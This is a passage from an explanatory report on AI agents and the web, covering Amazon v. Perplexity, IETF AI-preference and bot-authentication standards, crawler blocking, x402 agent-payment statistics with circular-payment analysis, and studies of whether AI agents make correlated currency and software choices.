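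The appeals court's decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), Comet runs on the shopper's own machine and requests Amazon's pages like any other browser. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about what to do next. The judges took their clearest account of how Comet works from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, the judges held that the user gained access and that the assistant was a tool. They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

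The ruling does not give agents a right to enter websites. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the judges limited it to the meaning of "access" in the hacking law and to the facts before them. The reasoning fits less well if an agent runs on its maker's servers and requests pages from there. The judges also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's analysis, pointed out that this leaves users exposed, because they are the ones who agreed to the terms.

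On September 10, the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to keep out Perplexity's assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 21 that Amazon had then turned to contract law in an amended complaint and had blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent was violating terms they had accepted. Meta had refused to remove Amazon from Muse, and Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing.

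Amazon can therefore still exclude an agent it can detect. A large retailer has the engineers to do that and the lawyers to enforce its terms, while a small shop would probably have to rely on its hosting company or network provider.

### The AI Preferences working group

Robots.txt covers which pages a crawler may fetch, but not what its operator does with them afterward. In early 2025 the IETF formed the AI Preferences working group to let sites say how they want their content used. The group's charter, IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes technical enforcement, crawler authentication and audits of AI training, so even a finished standard would only let sites make requests.

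The group seemed close to agreement after meeting in Brussels in spring 2025. Many new participants then joined, and the final call for objections failed, as the chairs conceded in IETF slides that autumn. The chairs thought the group could agree on a preference about AI training, but were much less hopeful about one on using pages to answer questions. At a meeting in Zürich in October, participants tried defining preferences by what a system outputs instead of what it takes in, according to Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025). By March 2026 the group had removed many of the contentious terms.

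The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record three days of argument about boundaries such as the one between search and AI training. A site might want to appear in search results without contributing to a model, but search engines now use AI to rank pages, and some participants feared that a site that refused training would lose its listing. In one poll, 75% of the room voted to drop a requirement that search excerpts be verbatim, partly so that engines could translate them. Publishers worried more about AI answers that replace visits to their sites. Two participants cited data showing that crawling for such answers was displacing search traffic. Another objected that controlling what people do with published information conflicts with the idea of an open web. Another warned that users could get around a site's rules by pasting a page's address into a chatbot.

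In August the group published a draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) with two terms, *train-ai* and *search*. A site that refuses training but accepts search would write "train-ai=n, search=y". If several statements about a page conflict, the most restrictive one applies, but recipients may ignore them all. August was also the charter's deadline for sending a finished vocabulary to the IETF's leadership, but the draft carries a notice that nothing in it reflects consensus.

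The definition of training also changed. In April most participants favored a definition covering any AI model, and the group agreed to avoid mentioning a model's parameters. The August text covers only changes to the "learned parameters" of models that generate content, so a company could train a spam filter on a page without violating the site's stated preference. The group is still trying to separate a third use, AI answers, according to AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese guide for site owners. A participant from EDRLab, a digital publishing organization, had asked why the group spent so much time on search while setting aside AI answers.

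### The four companies' opt-out

In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a simpler signal. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the robots.txt syntax but proposes groups that name a purpose, such as AI training, where they would normally name a crawler. A site can then refuse training by every participating company at once without keeping a list of their crawlers.

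Kelley works for Anthropic, and the proposal is an individual draft that the working group has not adopted. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, complained that much of the coverage ignored how the announcements related to the ongoing standards process. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, but few can get four of the largest AI companies to implement one. Because the IETF gives weight to deployment, the working group will find it hard to choose a training signal that these companies' crawlers don't read.

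The companies also kept control of what the signal means, and *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reported that they were handling it differently. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) gives two examples. Google will also apply it to grounding, the use of pages to support Gemini's answers. Microsoft will stop treating two older page settings, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on March 1, 2027, so a site that relies on them will lose its Microsoft opt-out unless it makes a change.

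Site owners gained a common way to refuse AI training, which they had wanted and the working group had not delivered in almost two years. But training was already the question closest to agreement, and apart from Google's addition, the companies' offer leaves AI answers for later.

### Signed requests

A robots.txt signal is of little use against a crawler that hides its identity. Web Bot Auth, a separate IETF effort, lets honest operators prove that requests come from their bots. The operator publishes a public key at a standard web address and keeps the matching private key, which the bot uses to sign each request. A header in the request shows where to find the public key. The site, or a network company acting for it, fetches the key and checks the signature. An impostor that copies the bot's name fails this check because it doesn't have the private key.

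*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026), set out the design in June, and an IETF working group had adopted it as a draft by September. A signature only identifies the sender, so each site still has to decide whom to admit. If most sites leave that decision to a few network companies, an unknown developer will need those companies' approval to reach much of the web. The working group is supposed to avoid creating such choke points, but a signature format can't determine whose list of approved bots sites use.

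*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to separate wanted from unwanted traffic, and to limit its rate, without tying requests to a specific sender. This would suit people who don't want every page their agent reads linked to one identity, but a site with a grievance against a particular company would learn less about who sent each request.

### Proof of work, default blocking and paid crawling

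Open-source projects, which often run public code archives on donated servers, needed protection before a standard was ready. In January 2025 the developer Xe Iaso released Anubis after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's code server. Anubis makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before showing the page. The browser combines text from the server with different numbers until the hash of the result begins with enough zeros. Finding a hash that begins with four hexadecimal zeros takes an average of 16⁴, or 65,536, attempts.

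GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, installed Anubis and recorded about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, of which only 3% passed Anubis's challenge. Some of the rest may have come from people whose browsers block scripts, but most very probably came from bots.

Anubis's puzzle takes a crawler very little computing time to solve. A processor that computes 10 million hashes a second solves it in about 7 milliseconds, and an old phone that computes 100,000 a second takes about 0.7 seconds. The resulting pass is normally good for a week. Anubis worked at first mainly because many crawlers did not run the script or keep the pass. In August 2025 the code-hosting site Codeberg reported that some crawlers were now solving the puzzles.

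In September 2024, Cloudflare gave customers a button to block AI crawlers, and more than a million used it. On July 1, 2025, it made blocking the default for new customers' sites, though owners could change the setting. It also began testing pay per crawl, in which Cloudflare answers a crawler's page request with a price and the web's long-unused "payment required" code, 402. The crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site. Crawlers must sign their requests so that nobody can run up charges in another company's name.

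Suppose a site charged crawlers a tenth of a cent per page. At the ratios of pages crawled to visitors referred that Cloudflare measured in July 2025, it would earn about $38 for every visitor Anthropic sent it and half a cent for every visitor from Google. A modest price could make up for lost visits if the crawler's operator chose to pay rather than stop crawling. Operators are more likely to pay large publishers than ordinary blogs, whose pages they can easily do without.

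Default blocking also left a gap because Google used the same crawler for ordinary search and for the AI summaries above its results. A site could not block one use without losing the other. Sites still depended on visitors from Google, so Google could take their pages for AI answers on terms that newer companies could not get.

### Who gained control

| Response | Who decided | Who else had a voice |
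|---|---|---|
| AI Preferences vocabulary | Nobody yet; the chairs must find rough consensus | Anyone who joined the mailing list or meetings |
| Shared training opt-out | Four AI companies, each for its own crawlers | IETF participants, who could comment on the draft |
| Web Bot Auth | An IETF group for the format; sites and network companies for admission | Anyone who joined the group |
| Proof-of-work gates | Each project's administrators | Visitors and crawler operators, only by complaining |
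| Default blocking and pay per crawl | Cloudflare | Customers, who could change the setting, and publishers that backed the launch |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Federal judges | The two companies and groups that filed briefs |

Heavy crawling clearly caused most of these responses. The AI Preferences group would hardly exist without it, and Iaso wrote Anubis because of one crawler. But the crawlers' operators wanted pages and did not mean to provoke defenses. Their traffic backfired like that of the trading bots on Base, which led to a higher fee that the bots then had to pay.

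The large AI companies have some power over the standard because they operate the crawlers that site owners most want to restrain. They can decide how their crawlers interpret a line in robots.txt, and the October announcements show them doing so deliberately. An agent using one of their services has none of this power, and a small company that sent just as many requests would more likely be blocked than consulted.

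Network companies gained more because they can enforce rules, while compliance with robots.txt is voluntary. In September 2025, while the IETF group was still arguing over its vocabulary, Cloudflare added its own statement of preferences to the robots.txt files it manages for about 3.8 million domains. By default, the statement allowed search and refused AI training. Cloudflare doesn't control these sites, since customers can opt out or move to a competitor, but it can change the default for millions of them in a day, which no crawler operator or working group can do.

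The controls also affect crawlers that had little to do with why publishers adopted them. By early 2026, *The New York Times* was blocking the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages, and *The Guardian* had limited the archive's access, because publishers feared that AI companies would collect their articles from the archive.

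## Payment standards built for AI agents

AI crawlers burden websites without paying them, which makes the crawler operators' economic weight hard to measure, whereas payments provide better evidence of it. Several companies have released protocols that let an AI agent buy data, software services or computing power without opening an account or asking a person to approve each purchase. The most widely used is x402, which Coinbase introduced in May 2025. Public blockchains had recorded almost 200 million x402 payments by September 2026, but analysts could trace very little of the money to AI agents buying things.

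### How an x402 payment works

Suppose an agent is buying a weather forecast that costs one cent. It sends an ordinary request for the page. The seller's server responds with status code 402, "Payment Required", and its payment terms, including the price, currency, blockchain and address. The agent's software signs an authorization for the payment and repeats the request with the signature in a header. The server normally forwards the authorization to a facilitator, a service that checks it and submits it to the blockchain. The server then returns the forecast with a receipt.

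According to Polygon's *How it works*, a payment takes two round trips between agent and server and requires no signup. The facilitator never holds the money, and Cloudflare describes the facilitator as optional because a seller can connect to the blockchain directly.

Almost all x402 payments use USDC, a stablecoin that the company Circle issues and aims to keep at one dollar. USDC supports EIP-3009, which lets a holder sign a transfer for someone else to submit. The facilitator submits it and pays the gas fee, so the agent doesn't need any ETH. A payment on Base uses about 86,000 gas, which costs about 0.09 cents at Base's minimum fee and an ETH price of $2,000. A fixed card fee could be many times the price of the forecast.

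### Other protocols and who governs them

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* distinguishes shopping on a person's behalf, such as booking a flight, from tiny payments between programs. Existing card systems can handle the shopping, while x402 and the newer Machine Payments Protocol were built for the tiny payments.

| Standard | Purpose | Who develops or governs it |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Paying for a web request, usually in stablecoins | The x402 Foundation |
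| Machine Payments Protocol (MPP) | Payments between programs, on a blockchain or by conventional means | Stripe and Tempo, with contributions from Visa |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | Buying from a merchant during a conversation with an AI assistant | OpenAI and Stripe |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Proving that a user authorized a purchase | Google |
| Trusted Agent Protocol (TAP) | Extending card networks' checks to agents' purchases | Visa |
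| ERC-8004 | Listing agents and rating them | Its proposers, through Ethereum's open proposal process |

The companies behind these standards often support more than one. According to a16z crypto's *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, Google has built x402 into its own protocol. In July 2026, Coinbase finished handing x402 to a new foundation (Linux Foundation, 2026). The foundation's 40 members include Coinbase, Circle, Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services, Google, Mastercard, Shopify, Stripe and Visa. Anyone can submit a change to the code, but the members are companies and industry bodies rather than the people whose agents pay.

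An agent that can pay strangers also needs a way to judge them. ERC-8004, which launched on Ethereum's main network in January 2026, provides three public registries for this. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token that points to a description of its services. The reputation registry holds customers' ratings, and the validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

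Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied the identity and reputation registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base through May 13. They counted about 173,000 registrations, but only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and a working service. The top 1% of wallets owned more than half of the registered agents on Ethereum and Base.

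The ratings were no more reliable. An owner can't rate their own agent from the wallet that controls it, but can easily open other wallets and use those. The median cost of creating or ruining a reputation was less than six cents on Ethereum and less than one cent elsewhere. Xiong and colleagues flagged 91% of reviewers on Base as coordinated fake identities. Without their ratings, 87% of the rated agents there had no valid feedback left.

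Registrations have kept growing. In late October, ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, a page from a little-known data site, listed 1.68 million registrations, 12% of them with a readable description. Registering is so cheap that the count gives little idea of how many agents exist, let alone how much they spend.

### What the payment totals hide

Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported figures from the analytics company Chainalysis that suggest rapid growth. The total number of x402 payments on Base rose from about 1,500 in mid-2025 to more than 138 million a little over a year later. Over 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes. About 90% of qualifying active wallets received another deposit within 30 days, which Grigera Naón interprets as a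 sign that developers are funding ongoing work.

Payments have fallen sharply since late 2025, but the cumulative total doesn't show this because it can only rise. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted 64 million payments on Base in November 2025, but an average of about 145,500 a day, or 4.4 million a month, from January to late June 2026. The number of wallets making payments fell from 175,234 in October to 14,581 in January. Quick spending and repeated deposits are also weak evidence of real demand, because an operator who funds a group of wallets to pay itself would produce the same pattern.

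The most useful measurements give dollar values and try to exclude payments that aren't real purchases. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, did this for TRM Labs, another analytics company. Visa used adjusted data from the research firm Artemis.

| Measurement | Coverage | Payments | Unadjusted value | Value after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 17, 2025, to June 23, 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $12.8 million |
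| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa | x402, May 2025 to April 21, 2026 | 109.6 million | Not given | $15.0 million |

The unadjusted values are consistent, since Ling and colleagues found another $9 million on Solana. The screened values differ because analysts disagree about what to remove. Even figures from a single provider can conflict. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* cites Artemis data in which the busiest month had 4.85 million payments. Twelve such months would total 58 million, far below the 109.6 million in Visa's supposedly adjusted count. In the same data, monthly value fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026.

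MPP is much smaller. According to Visa, it handled about $25,000 in 115,000 transactions in its first few weeks, in the spring of 2026. Dune's *Agentic Payments* notes that MPP also supports payments off the blockchain, which public counts don't include.

Transaction counts on other networks should be read with the same caution. *x402 Protocol Fuels 1.4M AI Agent Transactions on Ripple XRPL* (Francis, 2026) reported 1.43 million agent transactions on the XRP Ledger in July, but merchants had received only 4,463 XRP, or about 0.003 XRP per transaction. By October the network was handling 8 million such payments a month, according to *AI Agents Made 8 Million Payments on the XRP Ledger* (Daodu, 2026).

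### Separating purchases from circular payments

To detect fake trading, analysts usually look for robotic timing, identical amounts, or many wallets funded from one source. These signs are unreliable for agents because a genuine agent is automated, may make thousands of identical payments of a tenth of a cent, and often gets its money from a company that funds many customers' agents.

Ling and colleagues asked instead whether the money ever reached anyone outside the payer's group. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual funder or a deliberately chosen address pattern, then followed the money through each group.

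| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a group that no money left | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in a linked group that some money did leave | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025 and stopped within two seconds of each other. In a larger linked group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the original funder. This group made almost a quarter of all x402 payments on Base in the period studied, at a net cost of the $6,917 that the recipient did not return. Ling and colleagues make no claim about intent, and the group could belong to a business that manages wallets for real customers, but these payments can't be counted as purchases by independent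 buyers.

People have reasons to inflate the numbers, since public lists rank services by completed payments and some tokens are promoted by citing x402 traffic. Token speculation also caused the first surge, in October 2025, when buyers used x402 to create a token called PING.

Even the payments that left a group may not be purchases. Only $187,861 can be shown to have gone to a service in Coinbase's public catalog from a payer with no identified link to it, though some of the other recipients may be private sellers that the catalog doesn't list. If all the payments were genuine, including those within linked groups, the total would be $20.3 million. Blockchain evidence can't narrow that range much further.

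The catalog is another reason to expect a figure toward the lower end. It listed 25,163 services on Base, but these used only 811 distinct payment addresses, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10. Two sellers had generated over three-quarters of the listings from templates.

Artemis uses its own filter to flag wallets that pay themselves or pass money in circles. Four Pillars' *x402 on Polygon* reports that the filter flagged an average of 64% of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026, and 90% on the highest day. Artemis keeps the detailed rules private so that projects can't evade them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. For one 30-day period, a16z crypto compared a reported $24 million in payments with the $3 million recorded on the blockchain and the $1.6 million left after Artemis's filter. Because a16z crypto invests in crypto companies, it had little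 reason to prefer the lowest figure.

### Agents and ordinary scripts

A real purchase might still come from an ordinary script. A program that buys the same price feed every hour leaves the same record whether or not it uses a language model.

To estimate agents' share, Hodge first removed self-payments, large flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Hodge then looked for payers that behaved like agents. A permissive test counted payers as agents if their payments averaged under a dollar and varied in amount. A strict test also required activity over several months and either an ERC-8004 registration or payments to more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining value, or $1.9 million, under the permissive test and 0.6%, or about $154,000, under the strict test.

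Hodge estimated agents' spending in 2026 at roughly $5,000–11,000 a month, which is consistent with the strict test. The permissive total would average about $120,000 a month over the 16 months since x402's launch.

Both tests depend on the assumption that agents shop around. An agent that always bought from the same service at the same price would fail, and Hodge concedes that many agents may work this way. A script that varied its purchases could also pass. An ERC-8004 registration doesn't prove much either, because anyone can easily create one.

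The timing of payments provides some independent evidence. Ling and colleagues found that payers in the linked groups were active at a nearly constant rate around the clock, while customers of other advertised services had a strong daily rhythm. The rhythm suggests that people started much of the work, although their agents may have chosen what to buy. The rhythm doesn't help distinguish an agent from a script that someone runs during office hours.

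### A small share of the chains' traffic

x402 payments account for a small share of the gas used on Base. The 136.7 million payments that Ling and colleagues studied used about 12 trillion gas. Over a similar nine-month period, trading bots searching widely for profitable trades used roughly 20 times as much on failed attempts alone. Those bots led Base to raise its minimum fee, which also raised the cost of agents' payments.

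Ling and colleagues put the total gas cost of the payments at about $356,000, while a broader sample of receipts gave an estimate of $143,000. By either estimate, the facilitators spent an amount comparable to the $187,861 that demonstrably reached independent services in the catalog.

x402 has a larger share of one technical function. It accounted for 97% of the USDC transfers on Base that used EIP-3009 authorizations, but only 5.7% of their value, because a few transfers of more than $1,000 carried most of the money. If Circle or Base wanted to retain those large users, x402's impressive count would give it little bargaining power.

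### Rules that changed, and rules designed in advance

There is no well-documented case of AI agents' payments changing a rule of Bitcoin, Ethereum or Base. The best candidates are changes to x402 itself. *Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, December 2025) credited the new version to six months of real use. Version 2 laid the groundwork for letting a wallet access past purchases without paying again, and made it easier to use several facilitators. Repeated payments are slow and expensive for an agent that makes many requests, so experience with heavy use probably influenced the design.

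That experience may not have involved agents. Reppel and colleagues cited over 100 million payments, which probably included the 27 million that three wallets had just made to themselves. Developers chose the changes and invited comments for two weeks. Users who found x402 slow could give the developers a reason to improve it, but did not force any particular solution.

A facilitator's fee is another possible case. The largest facilitator on Base, evidently Coinbase's, settled payments for free until January 1, 2026. It now charges $0.001 per settlement after the first 1,000 each month, according to Stablecoin Insider's *How to price an x402 API in USDC*. At that price, the linked group's 31.6 million payments would have cost about $31,600 in fees, over four times what the group had spent.

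As on Base, cheap processing attracted enormous traffic and a higher price followed. The timing doesn't show why the facilitator began to charge, and companies often end free offers once a product is established. If heavy use prompted the fee, most of that use was circular payments rather than purchases by agents. x402 payments had their largest lasting fall when the fee took effect, although several big groups of wallets also shut down that month.

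Other features are meant for agents that aren't yet common. x402 has an "upto" option, which lets a buyer authorize a maximum and the seller charge for actual use. This would suit an agent that doesn't know how long a computation will take. Ling and colleagues found only 11 addresses advertising it, and these had earned at most $1,041 in total, including payments under the ordinary fixed-price option. Another option, batch settlement, lets a buyer deposit money once and sign a voucher for each request, so a seller can collect many payments in one blockchain transaction.

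Agents' past choices did not decide the default currency either. A seller can write a price as "$0.01" and let the x402 software select a stablecoin. x402's *Networks & Token Support* lists USDC as the default on Base, Solana, Polygon and most other chains with a configured default. x402's *Default Assets for EVM Chains* calls for the stablecoin that a chain has officially endorsed and otherwise encourages the chain's team to choose one, with no criterion based on agents' past use.

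Hodge found that 99.6% of the value moved through x402 was in USDC. This is weak evidence that agents prefer USDC, because nearly every seller asks for it. Agents may still prefer stablecoins, as language models did in an experiment that Wu (2026) describes in *Where AI meets blockchain*.

### How much the early defaults matter

On present figures, AI agents spend too little to steer a major protocol. Hodge estimates that they spend at most $11,000 a month, enough to fill Bitcoin's blocks for about five hours at the low fees users paid in the summer of 2025.

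The companies that process the payments have more influence. Ling and colleagues attributed 64% of payments on Base to one facilitator and 68% of those on Solana to another operator. The Base facilitator used many addresses, nine of which had almost identical shares, so a casual observer could mistake it for several competing companies. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports less concentration across several chains in May 2026, with shares of 33% for Coinbase, 25% for Dexter and 14% for PayAI.

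A facilitator can change its price or refuse to serve a network without asking the agents or the x402 Foundation. Its power is limited because sellers can use another facilitator or run their own. The default facilitator in the x402 packages works only on test networks, so every seller who wants real payments has to choose another or run one.

Early choices matter even when volumes are small, because they can last for years. Bitcoin's minimum relay fee stayed the same for almost ten years, and TLS 1.3 still includes a workaround for faulty equipment from 2017. A seller can replace USDC by naming another token, but a token without EIP-3009 support may require an extra approval before the first payment. If agents become major customers, sellers will already have built software, accounts and records around USDC, and changing them will cost more than it does today.

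The opposite outcome is also plausible. x402 is young, its current users could switch easily, and large companies are backing several alternatives. Most payments made through this default have been circular, so it has had little chance to win loyal customers.

Version 2 of x402 lets developers set preferences such as "prefer Solana" or "only use USDC", which the software uses to choose among the terms a seller offers. If millions of agents used the same preference, sellers would have reason to offer the preferred terms, even if no agent had compared the options. Whoever set the preference would have most of the influence, unless the agents' models tended to make the same choice on their own.

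## Whether AI agents choose alike

A fleet of AI agents can change a default only if its members tend to make the same choices, since opposite choices cancel out. Agents running the same model often choose alike without being told to. Agents running models from different companies agree less, and a new version of a model can reverse the previous version's choices.

### How correlation changes the arithmetic

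Suppose each of *N* agents picks option A with probability *p*, and any two agents' choices have a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always match. The share of the fleet that picks A then has a variance of

Var = *p*(1 − *p*)[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*].

As the number of agents grows, the term divided by *N* shrinks toward zero, but *ρ* stays the same. With a million independent agents and two equally likely options, the standard deviation of the share choosing one option is √(0.25/1,000,000), or 0.05 percentage points, so the split is almost exactly even every time. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about √(0.25 × 0.2), or 22 percentage points, the same as for five independent agents.

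Agents' choices can have a correlation of 0.2 without the agents copying one another. This would happen if a common influence, such as the wording of their instructions, made every agent 72% likely to pick A in half of cases and 28% likely in the other half.

The agents' average preference matters as well as the correlation between their choices, which describes how far a fleet may stray from its expected split. If each of a million agents has a 95% chance of choosing USDC, about 95% of them will choose it even if they choose independently. A known preference like this can keep a token the default for years. Correlation matters more when nobody knows which way the fleet will go, or when something changes all the agents at once.

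Shared timing can also have a large effect. A Bitcoin block has room for about 5,000 payments of 200 virtual bytes. If a million agents each waited to send one until the fee rate fell to 1 sat/vB, their payments would fill 200 blocks, or about 33 hours of Bitcoin's capacity. Agents that needed to pay sooner would have to bid more, so the group would lose some of the savings from waiting.

### Why copies lean the same way

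Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Given the same text, they assign essentially the same probability to each possible answer. Software then picks an answer partly at random, so the copies often differ when the probabilities are close but rarely when one answer is much more likely than the rest.

Shared instructions, such as a common x402 payment preference, can make agents choose alike even if they run different models.

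The tools that agents use also affect their choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes tests in a mock online store, where products' market shares depended on which model did the shopping. A product's position on the page also significantly affected the choice, and telling agents to ignore position did little to reduce the effect. In a quarter of the experiments, a single AI rewrite of a product's description significantly increased its market share. Whoever arranges the page or writes the descriptions can therefore influence many agents at once.

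Coding agents' choices also depend on the project they are working on. Amplifying's *How AI coding agents choose your stack* quotes instructions that tell Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to imitate a project's style and use its existing libraries. Such instructions favor whatever developers chose earlier.

Models from different companies also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between their errors. It suggests that this is because the models learned from much of the same internet text, had similar training on human feedback and have similar designs.

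Those correlations probably exaggerate the models' similarity. Each model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no sources. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that two models may agree more than chance would predict just because both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. Whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect anyway.

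### The Bitcoin Policy Institute's study

In March 2026 the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a nonprofit, published *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, a study of 9,072 responses from 36 AI models made by six companies. Each model received 28 scenarios, such as storing value for five years or paying for a service, and named its preferred form of money in its own words.

| Use of money | Bitcoin | Stablecoins | Ordinary currency and bank money |
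|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term savings | 79.1% | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Setting prices and keeping accounts | 47.0% | 29.5% | 15.7% |
| Everyday payments | 36.0% | 53.2% | 5.1% |
| Final settlement | 30.9% | 43.4% | 8.8% |
| All responses | 48.3% | 33.2% | 8.9% |

The institute emphasized that about 91% of the responses with a clear choice favored "digitally-native" money over traditional currency. This category includes stablecoins such as USDC, which is pegged to the dollar, so a model that chose USDC for payments was not really rejecting the dollar.

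The Bitcoin Policy Institute has an obvious interest in the result, and one author, David Zell, was previously director of policy at the Bitcoin company BTC Inc. But the institute published its methods in unusual detail, which makes their weaknesses easy to see. It says no prompt suggested a particular currency, but the standing instructions told models to consider censorship resistance, counterparty risk and long-term value preservation, which are standard arguments for Bitcoin. Some scenarios went further. Of the seven about savings, one specified minimal dependence on any single third party, another specified storage that did not rely on one institution, and a third specified independence from any country's monetary policy. Bitcoin's 79.1% for savings therefore partly measures how well models match a description to the product usually sold with it.

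The 9,072 responses are also weaker evidence than 9,072 independent answers would be, because they cover only 1,008 distinct pairings of model and scenario. Each model answered each scenario nine times under different randomness settings, except for some reasoning models that did not support those settings and answered nine times without them. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified the answers.

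The differences between models are more informative than the average. In figures from the Bitcoin Policy Institute, Bitcoin's share ranged from 17.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini to 91.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's models averaged 68% and OpenAI's 26%. Anthropic supplied 12 of the 36 models, so giving each company equal weight would lower Bitcoin's overall share from 48% to about 44%.

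The models' rates have a standard deviation of about 21 points. If a fleet ran on one model drawn at random from the study, this spread would imply a correlation of about 0.17 between its agents, close to the 0.2 in the earlier example. The figure pools very different scenarios, and copies of one model answering the same question would probably agree more often. The operator's choice of model could therefore matter far more than the number of agents.

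Updating a model could matter as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose Bitcoin in 88.5% of responses and never chose ordinary currency. Its successor, Sonnet 4.6, chose Bitcoin in 52% and ordinary currency in 27%. This drop counts against the institute's claim that more capable models prefer Bitcoin. So does the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest intelligence score in the study and chose stablecoins most often.

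The Bitcoin Policy Institute described the answers as "revealed preferences" in its press release, *Study* (2026), and told policymakers to prepare for agents that favor open monetary systems. Economists use that term for what people do when a choice requires them to give something up. In Blockworks' *Will AIs choose bitcoin?*, Byron Gilliam objected that the models had only stated a preference, probably one learned from what people had written about crypto over the years. A real agent would have to protect its keys, pass identity checks and find someone willing to take its money. The institute acknowledges in its list of limitations that the results "do not predict real-world adoption". In the x402 payments described earlier, agents and scripts paid almost exclusively in USDC because sellers asked for it.

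### What coding agents install

Coding agents provide better evidence because they act on their choices. An agent asked to "add user authentication" may select a product, install it and write the code that depends on it.

AI models choose from a fairly narrow range of software libraries when they write code. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that each model used only 32–39 distinct Python libraries across hundreds of varied tasks, and that models favored established ones.

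Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, gave Claude Code open-ended requests in four small software projects. They collected 2,430 responses from three Claude models and could identify a main choice in 2,073. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, made up 94% of the choices in its category, and Stripe made up 91% of those for payments. The well-known JavaScript library Redux was never the first choice. Ong and Vikati note that they can't tell whether the models chose a product for its quality or because it appeared more often in the training data.

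Their company, Amplifying, repeated the test on two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. *What Fable Actually Chooses* reports that in 21% of cases Fable 5 wrote its own code instead of using an outside product, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. The change was largest for caching, which keeps frequently used data ready for reuse. Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did 57% of the time. Opus 4.8, whose training data ends in the same month as Fable 5's, wrote its own code almost as often. After a model update, developers who typed the same request got a different kind of software.

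Other tests compared agents from different companies. Amplifying's *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)* (2026) compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026) describes the marketing company Armature's larger study, which also included Cursor. Latent Space's *Frontier AEO tracker* (2026) asked seven combinations of model and software to recommend products but did not test what they would install.

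| Comparison | What counts as agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models (Ong and Vikati) | Same top tool in a category, within one programming ecosystem | 18 of 20 categories (90%) |
| Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 (Amplifying) | Same tool for the same request | 80% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra (Latent Space) | Same leading product in a category | 88 of 121 categories (73%) |
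| Codex and Claude Code (Amplifying) | Same top choice in a category | 7 of 12 categories (58%) |
| Seven model setups (Latent Space) | All share one leading product | 28 of 61 categories (46%) |
| Claude Code, Codex and Cursor (Pinggy, on Armature's study) | All pick the same vendor for the same task | 42% |

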